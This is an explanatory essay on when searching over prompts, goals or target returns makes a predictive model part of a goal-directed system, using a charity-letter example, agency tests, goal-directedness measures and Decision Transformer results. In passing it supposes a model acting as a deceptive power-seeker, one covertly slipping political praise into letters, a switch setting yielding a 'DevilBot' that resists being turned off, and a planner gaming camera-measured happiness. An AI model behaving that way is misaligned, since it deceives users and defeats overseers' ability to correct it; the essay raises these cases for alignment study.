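# Who chooses the input: when searching over goals, prompts and target returns makes a predictive system goal-directed

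## Predictors, their inputs and whoever chooses the inputs

A predictor is a model trained only to give accurate probabilities for what comes next, or for what is true, given some input. A weather model that gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow is a predictor. So is a language model that has completed only its first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text from books, web pages and computer code. Neither needs a goal. But somebody or something has to supply the input, and may choose it to serve a goal. For example, a charity can try several instructions on the same language model and keep the one whose letters raise the most money. It is then less obvious whether the model and the chooser together pursue a goal, and which of the two has the preference.

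### What conditioning does

A predictor takes a conditioning input c as given and outputs p(y | c), the probability of an outcome y given c. The input might be a prompt, a goal or a proposed action, and the outcome might be the next word or tomorrow's rain. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model this way, as a distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. To produce a longer text, such as a letter, ordinary program code repeatedly draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

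A new c can change the output a good deal while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay as they were. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, a short scene in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. With Pat as a physicist, the story went on to a correct prediction that both fall at the same rate. With Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and the text then explained the mistake. Developers built early chat assistants by the same means. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a prompt made of fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, after which a helpful reply to the user's question became the likeliest continuation. (Today's assistants also go through further training that does alter the weights.)

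Conditioning a model on a prompt is more like giving it evidence than giving it an order. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a prompt as the observation that a certain text exists, from which the model infers what sort of world would have produced it. The inference can run backwards in time. For example, if we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. When they gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text saying that no single solution exists. When they labelled the same title a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it generated text announcing a full solution. The label made a confident document more likely, as prompts that mention success generally do, but it didn't guarantee a correct one.

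### Why accuracy alone expresses no preference

Developers commonly train predictors on the logarithmic loss, which is −log q when the model gave probability q to the outcome that occurred. If it rains on a share r of days like tomorrow and the model gives rain probability q, the average loss is −r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = r. The formula doesn't depend on whether anyone likes rain, so a farmer who wants rain and a couple who want a dry day for their wedding would train the same model.

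A small change to the training loss is enough to break that neutrality. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the research organisation LawZero, contrasts a classifier trained on the plain loss with one trained with double weight on one class, and counts only the second as having a preference. For example, if the true probability of rain is r and errors on rainy days are weighted twice as heavily, the best forecast moves from r to 2r/(1 + r), so a true 30% is reported as 46%. "Preference" is perhaps a strong word for this, since an inflated forecast steers nothing until someone acts on it. Still, the bias comes from whoever doubled the penalty, not from the weather.

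*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, makes the same distinction in its definition of an agent. One part of an agent is a world-model, which includes a rule T(z′ | z, a) for how likely each next state z′ is after action a in state z. On one of the two views it sets out, the other part is a utility function u that ranks whole histories. A delivery drone with a mislabelled map has a false world-model but may still have a good goal. A predictor has a world-model but no utility function.

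A clever enough system might treat accuracy as a goal and act on the world to make its forecasts come true. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, a person who had to predict the missing text of a manuscript could ring the Oxford librarian and ask, whereas GPT simply continues the text. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly assume that their predictor is myopic, meaning that each output is the best prediction available at that moment and is never chosen to make later predictions easier. They do not claim that every language model fits this description, and their list of what a language model might be inside includes a deceptive agent seeking power. But if a network does fit, any preference about the world has to come from somewhere else, and the input is the obvious place to look.

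### The selector and its criterion

Call whatever chooses c the selector. It may be a person, a fixed rule, a search algorithm or the model itself. Its criterion, J, gives each conditioning input a number, and a selector that follows the criterion takes

c* = argmax J(c),

which means the input with the highest value of J. When the selector tries or scores several inputs and keeps those that do best, the process is an outer search, "outer" because it runs outside the predictor.

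Suppose a charity has a frozen text model, meaning that the model's weights don't change. The charity has three prompts for a fundraising letter. The first is for a plain account of the charity's finances, the second for a friendly appeal, and the third for the story of one family. The charity mails each kind of letter to 1,000 people, and 20, 30 and 50 of them donate, respectively.

| Prompt | Recipients who donate | Choice of a selector that wants the most donations | Choice of a selector that wants the fewest |
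|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | | ✓ |
| Second | 3% | | |
| Third | 5% | ✓ | |

A manager who wants donations sets J(c) to the share of recipients who give, and takes the third prompt. A researcher who needs the weakest letter as a baseline for a study uses −J and takes the first. Both run the same model with identical weights, so nobody could tell from the weights which of them chose the prompt. Choosing a prompt at random would give an average of about 3.3%, so the manager's choice adds 1.7 percentage points and the researcher's subtracts 1.3. The spread between prompts limits how much any selector can change the result. If 3% of recipients had given in response to each of the three letters, the criterion would have made no difference.

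The charity had to measure the donation rates by mailing the letters and counting the gifts, because the model gives probabilities only for letters. It could instead use another predictor to forecast the response to each letter, but it would then inherit that predictor's mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues consider a version in which c is a proposed action, so choosing the input is the same step as deciding what to do. A planner that always picks the action after which cameras are predicted to show the happiest people may end up with people who only look happy on camera.

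Machine-learning researchers separated forecasts from goals well before large language models. In *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (2016), a model predicts future measurements, such as health, ammunition and score in a computer game, and a goal is a set of weights on those measurements. Moving all the weight from health to score may change which course of action looks best. The paper treats the usual reward signal of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, as another measurement.

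### Where a goal can sit

People discussing whether a language model "has goals" tend to conflate three different situations, which the charity's letters help to distinguish.

The predictor might have a goal of its own. For example, the model might put praise for one politician into its letters under all three prompts, worded so that readers were least likely to notice. That bias would be in the weights, so it would appear no matter who chose the prompt. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, describe a range of views on whether trained assistants do anything like this, but leave the question open. The views range from seeing the model as an alien agent that plays the assistant's part to seeing it as a neutral engine that runs the character as an operating system runs a program.

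A predictor can describe or imitate someone who has a goal without having that goal itself. Andreas illustrated this with a toy experiment about beliefs. He invented an encyclopedia written by three types of author: some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 short articles without labeling them by author. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% matched the first type of author, 33% matched the second, and 36% fitted only authors who believe everything. Because the network's articles could contradict one another, the beliefs in them can't be attributed to the network as a whole. Yet halfway through an article, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the author type with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also choose which point of view the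 network imitated. When he set its starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the propositions it generated were of that author's type.

Goals behave like beliefs in this respect. Every letter the charity sends asks for money, including the ones that raise 2%. If the researcher picks the worst prompt, the imitated author still asks for donations, but the criterion for choosing the prompt makes the arrangement as a whole collect as few as it can. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) likewise says that the underlying simulator has no goals of its own and that its characters only appear to have them. It also concedes that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the output can send email. That seems right for the person who receives the email, but the difference still matters to anyone who wants to know what the system will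 do under another prompt.

The remaining case is a system that has a goal because of how its inputs are chosen. International standards suggest this idea. The definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describe an AI system as something that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives", while a machine learning model only generates an inference or prediction from input data, so the objectives belong to the system. On this view, showing that a predictor has no goals does not show that a system using it has none. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a suitable training process makes a dangerous predictor improbable, but they add that their guarantees do not rule out its use in an agentic system, one that acts in pursuit of goals.

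"Human-defined" may be too narrow, though. Marks and colleagues imagine developers training an assistant to keep users engaged. The assistant might learn a crude internal mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would have engagement as a goal, and no person would have written the switching rule. The selector would be part of the network itself.

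An older response, which *Math for AI safety* calls a reflex, is that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs solely to the human operator. This is hard to fault in the case of the manager with her three prompts, because she wants the money and the model is her writing tool. It is less convincing if she leaves a program to choose the prompt without her.

### One choice or many

A manager who looks once at three figures and takes the highest is filtering. The essay *Selection vs Control* describes filtering as the most basic form of selection, with limited power because it has only one round. Stronger forms use many rounds. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, constructs a candidate, gets a score for it and tries again many times, and only the final answer counts. A program could also search in rounds by writing twenty variants of the charity's third prompt, scoring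 them, keeping the best few and varying those. The model would stay the same, but the charity might end up with a prompt that no person would have written, and perhaps a rate well above 5%.

The essay distinguishes selection from control, and its main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. The missile flies one path and gets feedback only about that path, and each turn changes which turns are still possible. A charity that writes to the same people every month is in a similar position, because a poor letter loses real donations and may affect how people read the next one. The essay even counts a row of slot machines with fixed odds as a control problem, because each pull wins or loses real money as well as giving the player information. One kind of process often runs inside the other. For example, a chess program plays one real game but searches many imagined positions before each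 move.

Feedback matters most when circumstances change. Say the public tires of the family story and the third letter's rate drops to 1%. If the charity chose only once, it keeps mailing that letter. If it checks the results every month, and still sends a few of the other letters to track their results, it will switch to the second prompt and get 3%. The selector makes this adjustment without any change to the model.

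A person can also decide whether to act on a system's scores. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky on Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best and leaves the driver free to ignore it. Karnofsky called such software a tool because it calculates which action would do best on some measure and reports the result, whereas an agent would carry out the action. The essay replies that drivers mostly do follow the directions, in large enough numbers to change traffic patterns, and that people check a system less the more they trust it. Both points can be true, because the driver makes the final choice only to the extent that she considers the alternatives.

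### Who selects in each case

The question for any such combination is whether the whole favours some outcomes and changes its behaviour when other means would reach them, and if so, how much of that comes from the choosing and how much was in the predictor already. Formal tests of goal-directedness can make the question more exact. The selector differs a good deal across the seven cases:

- With the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts the next action from records of past play, a person sets the total reward that the model takes as given.
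- In some later systems of that kind, the system sets this target for itself.
- In automatic prompt optimisation, a search algorithm tries out prompts on a frozen model.
- In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that look for better computer programs, a store of earlier programs and a rule for drawing on it decide what the model sees.
- When people consult a powerful predictor for research or advice, a person chooses the question.
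- When a language model runs in a loop, the model writes its own next prompt.
- In LawZero's Scientist AI, separate program code chooses the queries and decides what to do with the answers.

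## How to tell whether the whole system pursues a goal

Two tests from research on agents help show what choosing the input adds in the charity example. One is a yes-or-no test of whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The other is a score for how well a goal predicts what the system does. In the example, 2% of recipients gave after the plain account of the finances, 3% after the friendly appeal and 5% after the family story.

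### A test that changes what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had other effects on the world. The paper uses the example of a rock blocking a pipe to show that a thing can produce an outcome perfectly by accident. A rock of the right size can block the pipe as well as a plug that a plumber cut to fit, but only the plumber would have adapted to a wider pipe, by cutting a bigger plug.

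In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the right only one time in ten, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice starts heading left. It would do the same if the cheese's probabilities stayed the same but the ice changed so that the mouse usually slid the wrong way.

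Kenton and colleagues identify the mouse's goal by cutting causal links. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The mouse responds to changes in the cheese's location even though the cheese leads to nothing further in the example, so the cheese is the goal. As a check, the experimenter can make the mouse's choice of direction have no effect. A mouse that chose directions for their consequences should then stop responding to changes in the ice or the cheese's location.

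In the charity's case, the frozen model fails the test because its output does not depend on donation rates. If the public turned against family stories, the model would still write the same one. The manager chooses prompts by donation rate, so if she checks it every month, she will drop the family story once another letter does better. The manager and the model together therefore pass, and the system would still pass if a program that followed her rule replaced her. A selector that rolled a die would fail, because each prompt would keep its one-in-three chance whatever the public did.

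Cutting causal links also helps to identify the selector's goal. Suppose a charity uses a program that picks the prompt whose letter sends the most people to the charity's website, because visitors usually donate. If the payment page broke permanently, a manager who wanted donations would stop caring about visits, but the program would keep picking prompts that increase them. The program's goal is therefore visits, even if the charity wanted donations.

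The timing of a change matters when a manager measures once, makes a choice and never checks again. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that come before a system settles on its policy, when it can still adapt to them, from changes that come afterwards.

| Arrangement | Family story falls to 1% before the choice | Family story falls to 1% after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the family-story prompt and no selector | Writes the family story | Writes the family story |
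| Model and a manager who measures once | Mails the friendly appeal | Keeps mailing the family story |
| Model and a manager who measures every month | Mails the friendly appeal | Switches to the friendly appeal |

The manager who measures once passes the test while she is choosing, but the mailing that continues after she stops does not. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for a thermostat. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts and the finished policy generally does not. On their account, simple agents often get much of their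 goal-directedness from the process that made them.

That reasoning applies to predictors too, since different training data would have produced different weights. A predictor can aim only at accuracy inside a system that seeks reward, as one of the paper's examples shows. The example is a common reinforcement learning design that is close to a predictor with a selector. A component called the critic forecasts the reward that each action would bring, and a component called the actor takes the action with the highest forecast. Both count as agents in the analysis, but neither has the reward as its own goal. The critic maximises −(R − Y)², where R is the reward and Y is its forecast for the action taken, so its goal is accuracy. The actor's goal is a high Y. A researcher who drew the critic as the only agent would conclude that the system has no incentive to affect the world, which Kenton and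 colleagues say would be wrong. When they merge the two components into one decision-maker, the incentive to influence the world and the reward appears.

A selector can also adapt through its predictor. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make recommendation software safer by having it maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. If developers built that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and through it the recommendations. The software would still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. Likewise, a charity might choose letters by forecasting donations. The whole system adapts to the public if the charity keeps retraining the forecaster on new results. If the charity stops retraining it, the selector will keep picking the letter that would have done best last year.

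The proof that the test finds the right agents assumes, among other things, that agents respond optimally and can learn about the change. A manager who never received the monthly figures would fail the test even if she wanted donations, because she wouldn't know about the change. The method also merges two agents that share a goal into one. If the model were also trying to raise donations, the diagram would show a single agent with that goal, but not whether the model, the manager or both had it.

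### A score for how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random.

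To do this they need to know what somebody pursuing U would do, including somebody who pursues it badly. For every average utility that is attainable, they take the policy that reaches that average and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, this policy picks option d with probability proportional to exp(β U(d)). The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, at large positive values it is nearly always the best option, and at large negative values it is nearly always the worst. Then, for a system with policy π,

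MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | O) − log(1/n) ) ],

where m ranges over those policies, the sum runs over the system's decisions D, O is what the system observes before each decision and n is the number of options it has. The expectation E is over what the system really does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting m also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2) = −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the score. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

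For the charity, the decision is which of three prompts to use, and U is the donation rate in percentage points. If a manager always picks the family story, m predicts her choice better as β increases. In the limit, m gives the family story probability 1, so her score is ln 1 − ln(1/3) = ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. For a selector that picks at random, no β gives better predictions than β = 0, so the score is 0.

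| What the selector does | Best-fitting β | MEG for donations, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the family story 80% of the time and each other prompt 10% | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Always takes the family story | ∞ | 1.10 |
| Always takes the friendly appeal | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Always takes the plain account | −∞ | 1.10 |

Someone who always takes the friendly appeal is perfectly consistent but scores almost nothing, because consistency counts only as far as the goal explains it. Even the best-fitting m gives that prompt a probability of only 35%. The researcher who wants the weakest letter scores as high as the manager, because MEG is the same for avoiding an outcome as for seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for a policy that does worse than chance.

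An easy goal also lowers the score. If the friendly appeal also drew 5%, a manager who always mailed the family story would score ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41 nats, since you could no longer predict from the goal which of the two best letters she mailed. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect with a simulated agent on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. They computed optimal behaviour for goal regions of one to four squares. Measured against the true reward, MEG was 37.8 for one square and 18.9 for four. When their algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the true reward described its behaviour better.

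MEG is awkward to apply to the predictor alone. If nobody mails its letters, its score for donations is 0, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it does not affect. If somebody mails them and we treat each word as a decision, the baseline is a page of random words, which would raise almost nothing. Any readable letter would raise more, so the formula gives the model a score above 0, even though it would write the same letter to a public that hated it. MacDermott and colleagues also warn against scoring a language model on the text it outputs, since every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. Treating the choice of prompt as the decision is more informative. The frozen model takes no part in that choice, so the whole 1.10 nats comes from the selector.

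The two tests can disagree. Suppose the manager chose the family story once and never revisited the choice, and its rate then fell to 1%. The charity now always mails the worst of its three letters, so MEG is again 1.10 nats, as it would be if somebody wanted the fewest donations. By the causal test, nobody is steering any longer, which is the more sensible result. Or suppose all three letters draw 3%. MEG is then 0 whatever the manager does, because no prompt serves the goal better than another, yet she passes the causal test if she would choose whichever letter began to do better.

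MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the conditions measured, and suggest that studying interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from accidental ones. They also criticise the causal test because it depends on the modeller labelling some variables as "mechanisms", so the same mouse counts as an agent with the labels and not without them. They regard that test as theoretical, whereas they have run MEG on small simulations. It seems best to use the causal test to find out whether there is an agent, and MEG to measure how closely its choices follow a particular goal.

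### Where the system ends

The answers so far have depended on whether the system included the manager. In an online *FAQ*, porby builds this dependence into a definition of a "goal agnostic" system, which must meet two requirements. First, a random sample of the system's behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser with preferences about the outside world that nobody can correct. Second, the system must not be describable as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences it has whatever the input. Its utility function may concern only how it maps inputs to outputs.

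The machine in porby's example meets one of the two requirements but fails the other. With its switch to the left it does nothing, and with the switch to the right it becomes DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes and probably won't let anyone switch it back. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, because its behaviour depends on the switch. But a random setting gives DevilBot half the time, so the machine fails the requirement about random behaviour. Porby compares a language model's prompt to a switch with 10^500 positions (an illustrative number), only one of which gives DevilBot. A prompt chosen at random would almost never be that one, but an outer search may find it if the search criterion rewards what DevilBot does.

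Porby applied the definition of goal agnosticism to a thermostat. A thermostat has no preference about how warm the room is until someone sets a temperature. A thermostat "with temperature set to 72" does have a preference, so it is no longer goal agnostic. The only difference is whether the system includes the temperature setting. In the charity's case, the prompt plays the same role as that setting. The model has no preference about donations, but a system that includes the manager does. Porby also pointed out that adding trivial program code to a goal-agnostic system may or may not leave the whole system goal agnostic.

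Kenton and colleagues would give a different verdict on the thermostat set to 72, because it would keep switching on the heater even if the heater had started to cool the room. The two verdicts are compatible because setting the dial gives the device a preferred temperature but no ability to look for another way to reach it. The same may be true when someone conditions a predictor on a goal. The input can supply the preferred outcome, but the ability to change course has to come from what the predictor learned or from a selector that is still operating.

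Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the frame, meaning the choice of variables to include. If an analyst includes website visits in the diagram but leaves out donations, a manager who uses visits as a means to donations will seem to want visits for their own sake. A reasonable way to decide what to include is to start from what we want to predict. We need to consider only the model to predict what it will write under another prompt, but to predict next year's letters we also have to include whoever will be choosing.

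### The objection that goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think a better choice of frame cannot fix this dependence. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score such as MEG measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Most of their counterexamples are variations on the mouse.

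In one case there is no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so the mouse's wandering fits the hypothesis that it is after cheese. In another, a stone takes the mouse's place, and in a third, the cheese is a black hole that the mouse ends up in whichever way it goes. These cases count against MEG's verbal definition more than against its formula. If every option has the same utility, the only policy available for m is random choice, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept in a footnote that MEG is 0 without cheese, but they object that no behaviour could then score higher. I think this is a feature of the case rather than a fault in the measure. If all three of the charity's letters drew 3%, the manager's choice would be no evidence about whether she wanted donations. The black hole case does show that the description matters, because an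 analyst who counted the two routes as different outcomes could find a utility function that assigns one of them a higher utility.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. In the charity example, suppose gifts average $20. The family story then brings in both the most gifts and the most money, so a manager who always picks it scores 1.10 nats on either goal. An experiment can separate the two goals by offering her another prompt, whose letter persuades only 1% of recipients but brings in $300 from each donor. That is $3 per letter mailed, against $1 for the family story, so she will switch if she wants money but not if she wants many donors. But she might want money this year or money over ten years, and telling those apart takes another experiment. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this series of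 distinctions has no natural end.

The diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use assume that a single agent acts in an environment with no other agents. They don't cover two mice competing for the cheese, where each one's best move depends on the other's. Methods from game theory can handle two mice, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If two charities write to the same households and each chooses among three prompts, there are only nine combinations to consider. A language model that deals with many people and programs over weeks involves far too many for these methods.

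Rajcic and Søgaard also don't expect researchers to solve the problem by looking inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals leave no unique trace, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about internals in general. Andreas successfully read author types from his network's internal state while it ran, not from its raw weights. Researchers have continued to study both behaviour and internals, for instance in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

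*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, replies to the worry about interpretation that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. On this view the number is relative, but we can still make the comparison that matters here, between a predictor alone and a predictor with a selector. Two observers can disagree about whether the charity "really" wants donations and still agree about which letter goes out after the family story falls to 1%. They can also agree on the 1.10 nats once they have settled on donations as the utility and the prompt as the decision. Neither test can give them the system's one true goal, independent of the variables they chose. Rajcic and Søgaard want researchers to state the assumptions and to use the measures only where those hold, but they do not call the measures "fundamentally misguided".

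### How much choosing the selector does

A selector that compares 1,000 prompts can steer the system more than one that compares three. MEG for one decision among n options is at most log₂ n bits (ln n nats), so the manager's choice among three prompts can contribute at most 1.58 bits.

There is a more direct way to see why log₂ n is a limit. Suppose somebody draws n candidate prompts independently from one source, such as a language model, before seeing any scores. If the source produces a certain kind of prompt with probability q, the selector can choose that kind only if at least one of the n candidates belongs to it. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is never more than nq. Choosing therefore multiplies the probability of any result by at most n, and since each doubling is one bit, it adds at most log₂ n bits. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 would persuade 8% of recipients,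 a charity that draws 20 prompts has about a 2% chance of drawing at least one. That is almost 20 times the chance from a single draw, and a factor of 20 is 4.3 bits. For an even chance of finding a one-in-a-million prompt, the charity would have to draw about 693,000, which is 19.4 bits.

These bits limit how much selection can occur, but they don't measure how much it improves the results. If 20 letters all had a true donation rate of 3% and the charity mailed each to 1,000 people, the luckiest letter would typically bring in about 40 gifts instead of the expected 30. The selector would pick that letter from the 20, but using it would not raise the expected donation rate.

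The limit also fails when each new candidate depends on earlier scores. If a prompt has 20 features that can be present or absent, such as a child's name or a deadline, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible prompts. Drawing 21 of them at random gives about a 0.002% chance of including the best. But if each feature raises or lowers donations regardless of the others, somebody can start with one prompt, change each feature in turn and keep the changes that help. If the measurements are accurate, this finds the best prompt after 21 tests. Finding one prompt among 1,048,576 takes 20 bits, more than the log₂ 21, or about 4.4, that the limit allows.

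The extra bits come from the scores. Each of the 20 comparisons gives a one-bit answer about whether a feature helps, and the search uses that answer to decide what to try next. The limit for this kind of search must therefore be based on the number of answers instead of the number of candidates. If a search with fixed rules gets t answers, each with m possible values, it can end in at most mᵗ different ways, so the answers supply at most t log₂ m bits.

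This count is not enough either when a language model writes the new candidates after seeing the scores, because the model also uses what it learned in training about persuasive letters. To separate the two contributions, the charity could run the search twice with the same number of candidates, showing the model the scores in only one of the runs.

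## A person sets the target return: the Decision Transformer

The Decision Transformer is a predictor conditioned on a score. A person types the score she wants the system to reach, and the model predicts what a player who went on to reach that score would do next. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues built it from the same kind of network as the GPT language models and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. The charity's manager had three prompts to choose from, but the selector here can type any number. The obvious criterion is "the higher the better", which often works but can fail badly when results depend on luck.

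### From recorded episodes to a typed number

Training starts from records of whole episodes, such as games of Breakout. A record lists the state the player was in at each step, the action the player took and the reward that followed. The player may have been a poor one, and the model cannot try anything out for itself. Before training, a program works out the return-to-go for every step, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

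R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

For example, if the rewards in a four-step episode are 3, 0, 5 and 2, the returns-to-go are 10, 7, 7 and 2. The model receives three tokens per step, in the order return-to-go, state, action, and learns to predict each action from the tokens before it. It therefore learns what players did in a given state in episodes that went on to earn a given amount. The training loss does not favour episodes that earned more.

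When the system plays for real, nobody knows the return-to-go yet, so a person supplies it:

1. She types a target return, say 10, and the game supplies the first state.
2. The model predicts an action, and ordinary program code carries it out.
3. The game returns a reward and a new state.
4. The code subtracts the reward from the target. After a reward of 3, the target is 7.
5. The code adds the new target and state to the input, drops the oldest steps if the input has grown too long, and goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.

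*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the subtraction as closed-loop control, because each action depends on the rewards the system has received. The person sets the target return only once, at the start.

Chen and colleagues also trained networks to imitate the same records without return tokens, which gives an idea of how much the target adds. In the table below, Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and scores are scaled so that an expert gets 100. In Key-to-Door, the player gets a reward at a door only after picking up a key two rooms earlier. Random moves earn the reward 3.1% of the time.

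| Records the network learned from | Result without a target | Result with a high target |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one middling player | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| Hopper, a player that was still learning | 27.6 | 82.7 |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 episodes of random moves | 1.6% | 94.6% |

The middling player's episodes were probably much alike, so the target return made little difference, and most of the competence was already in the records. The random player had no competence, so nearly all of the model's competence came from conditioning on the target return, which picked out the rare episodes in which the player happened to take the key.

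### How closely results follow the request

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested a wide range of target returns and found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. The two matched almost perfectly on Pong and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In a few games, such as Seaquest, requesting a return above the best recorded score produced a result above that score, though the researchers said only that the model could sometimes do this.

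Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* that the result can be no better than the best recorded episode if the records make the target achievable and the code subtracts each reward from it in the usual way. In their toy example, the records hold three episodes, worth 75, 80 and 81. A request for 81 repeats the third episode, although following its opening action with different later actions would have earned more. A system can combine parts of episodes if something picks a new target at every step, but a person who types one number at the start doesn't do that.

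Later tests found that the control often works poorly even within the recorded range. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024, revised 2025), Tanaka, Abe and colleagues tracked the remaining target through episodes with Ant, a four-legged robot. The remaining target should reach zero as the episode ends, but for every target they set, it fell in nearly a straight line and finished far below zero. The system was earning more than they had asked for and not slowing down. They traced this to the network's attention scores, which set how much each token contributes to a prediction and were very low for the return tokens. With a redesigned network that had to use those tokens, the average error on Ant fell from 23.2 to 3.5, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100.

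In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), Yang and Zhang reported that existing models hardly responded to the target on HalfCheetah, one of the robots that had matched its targets well in 2021. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the range of targets tested. Tanaka and colleagues used HalfCheetah records from a player that was still learning, with targets between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns, and measured an average error of 7.2 for the Decision Transformer. Yang and Zhang used targets from the lowest to the highest score on the benchmark and measured an error of 30.9, though they averaged errors differently. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) also found that the Decision Transformer often missed targets with few records.

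There is less evidence outside games and robots, and some of it is discouraging. Wang (2026), in *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob*, trained a Decision Transformer on people's film ratings, with the sum of a user's next 20 ratings as the return. The model predicted the genre of the next film from the last 20 interactions. When Wang raised only the current target from low to high, the share of predictions for crime films rose by 1.8 percentage points. Overwriting all 20 return tokens in the input raised it by 23.6 points, but that amounts to inventing a history for the user. When the predicted genre matched the film's actual genre, ratings were only 0.004 stars higher with the high current target. On a second dataset, of anime ratings, neither change had any real effect. Wang points out that the test scores single predictions on old records and never runs the loop of acting and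 subtracting each reward from the target, so a working recommender might do better. The test does show that a target can change a model's output substantially without any sign of better results.

If the model barely responds to the number, it hardly matters who types it or why.

### Imitating success is a limited step

If the model responds to the target return exactly as it should, asking it for success has the same effect as training it only on successful episodes. Chen and colleagues found that a network trained only on the successful Key-to-Door episodes succeeded in 95.1% of trials, about the same as the Decision Transformer when asked for success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) calls both methods success conditioning and analyses them together. AI developers also use the second method with language models when they sample many answers, keep the correct ones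 and train the model on those.

By Bayes' rule, the new policy is

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s),

where π₀(a | s) is the probability that the recorded player takes action a in state s, Q(s, a) is that player's chance of success after taking a, and V(s) is the player's chance of success from s overall. An action that leads to success more often than average becomes more likely, in proportion.

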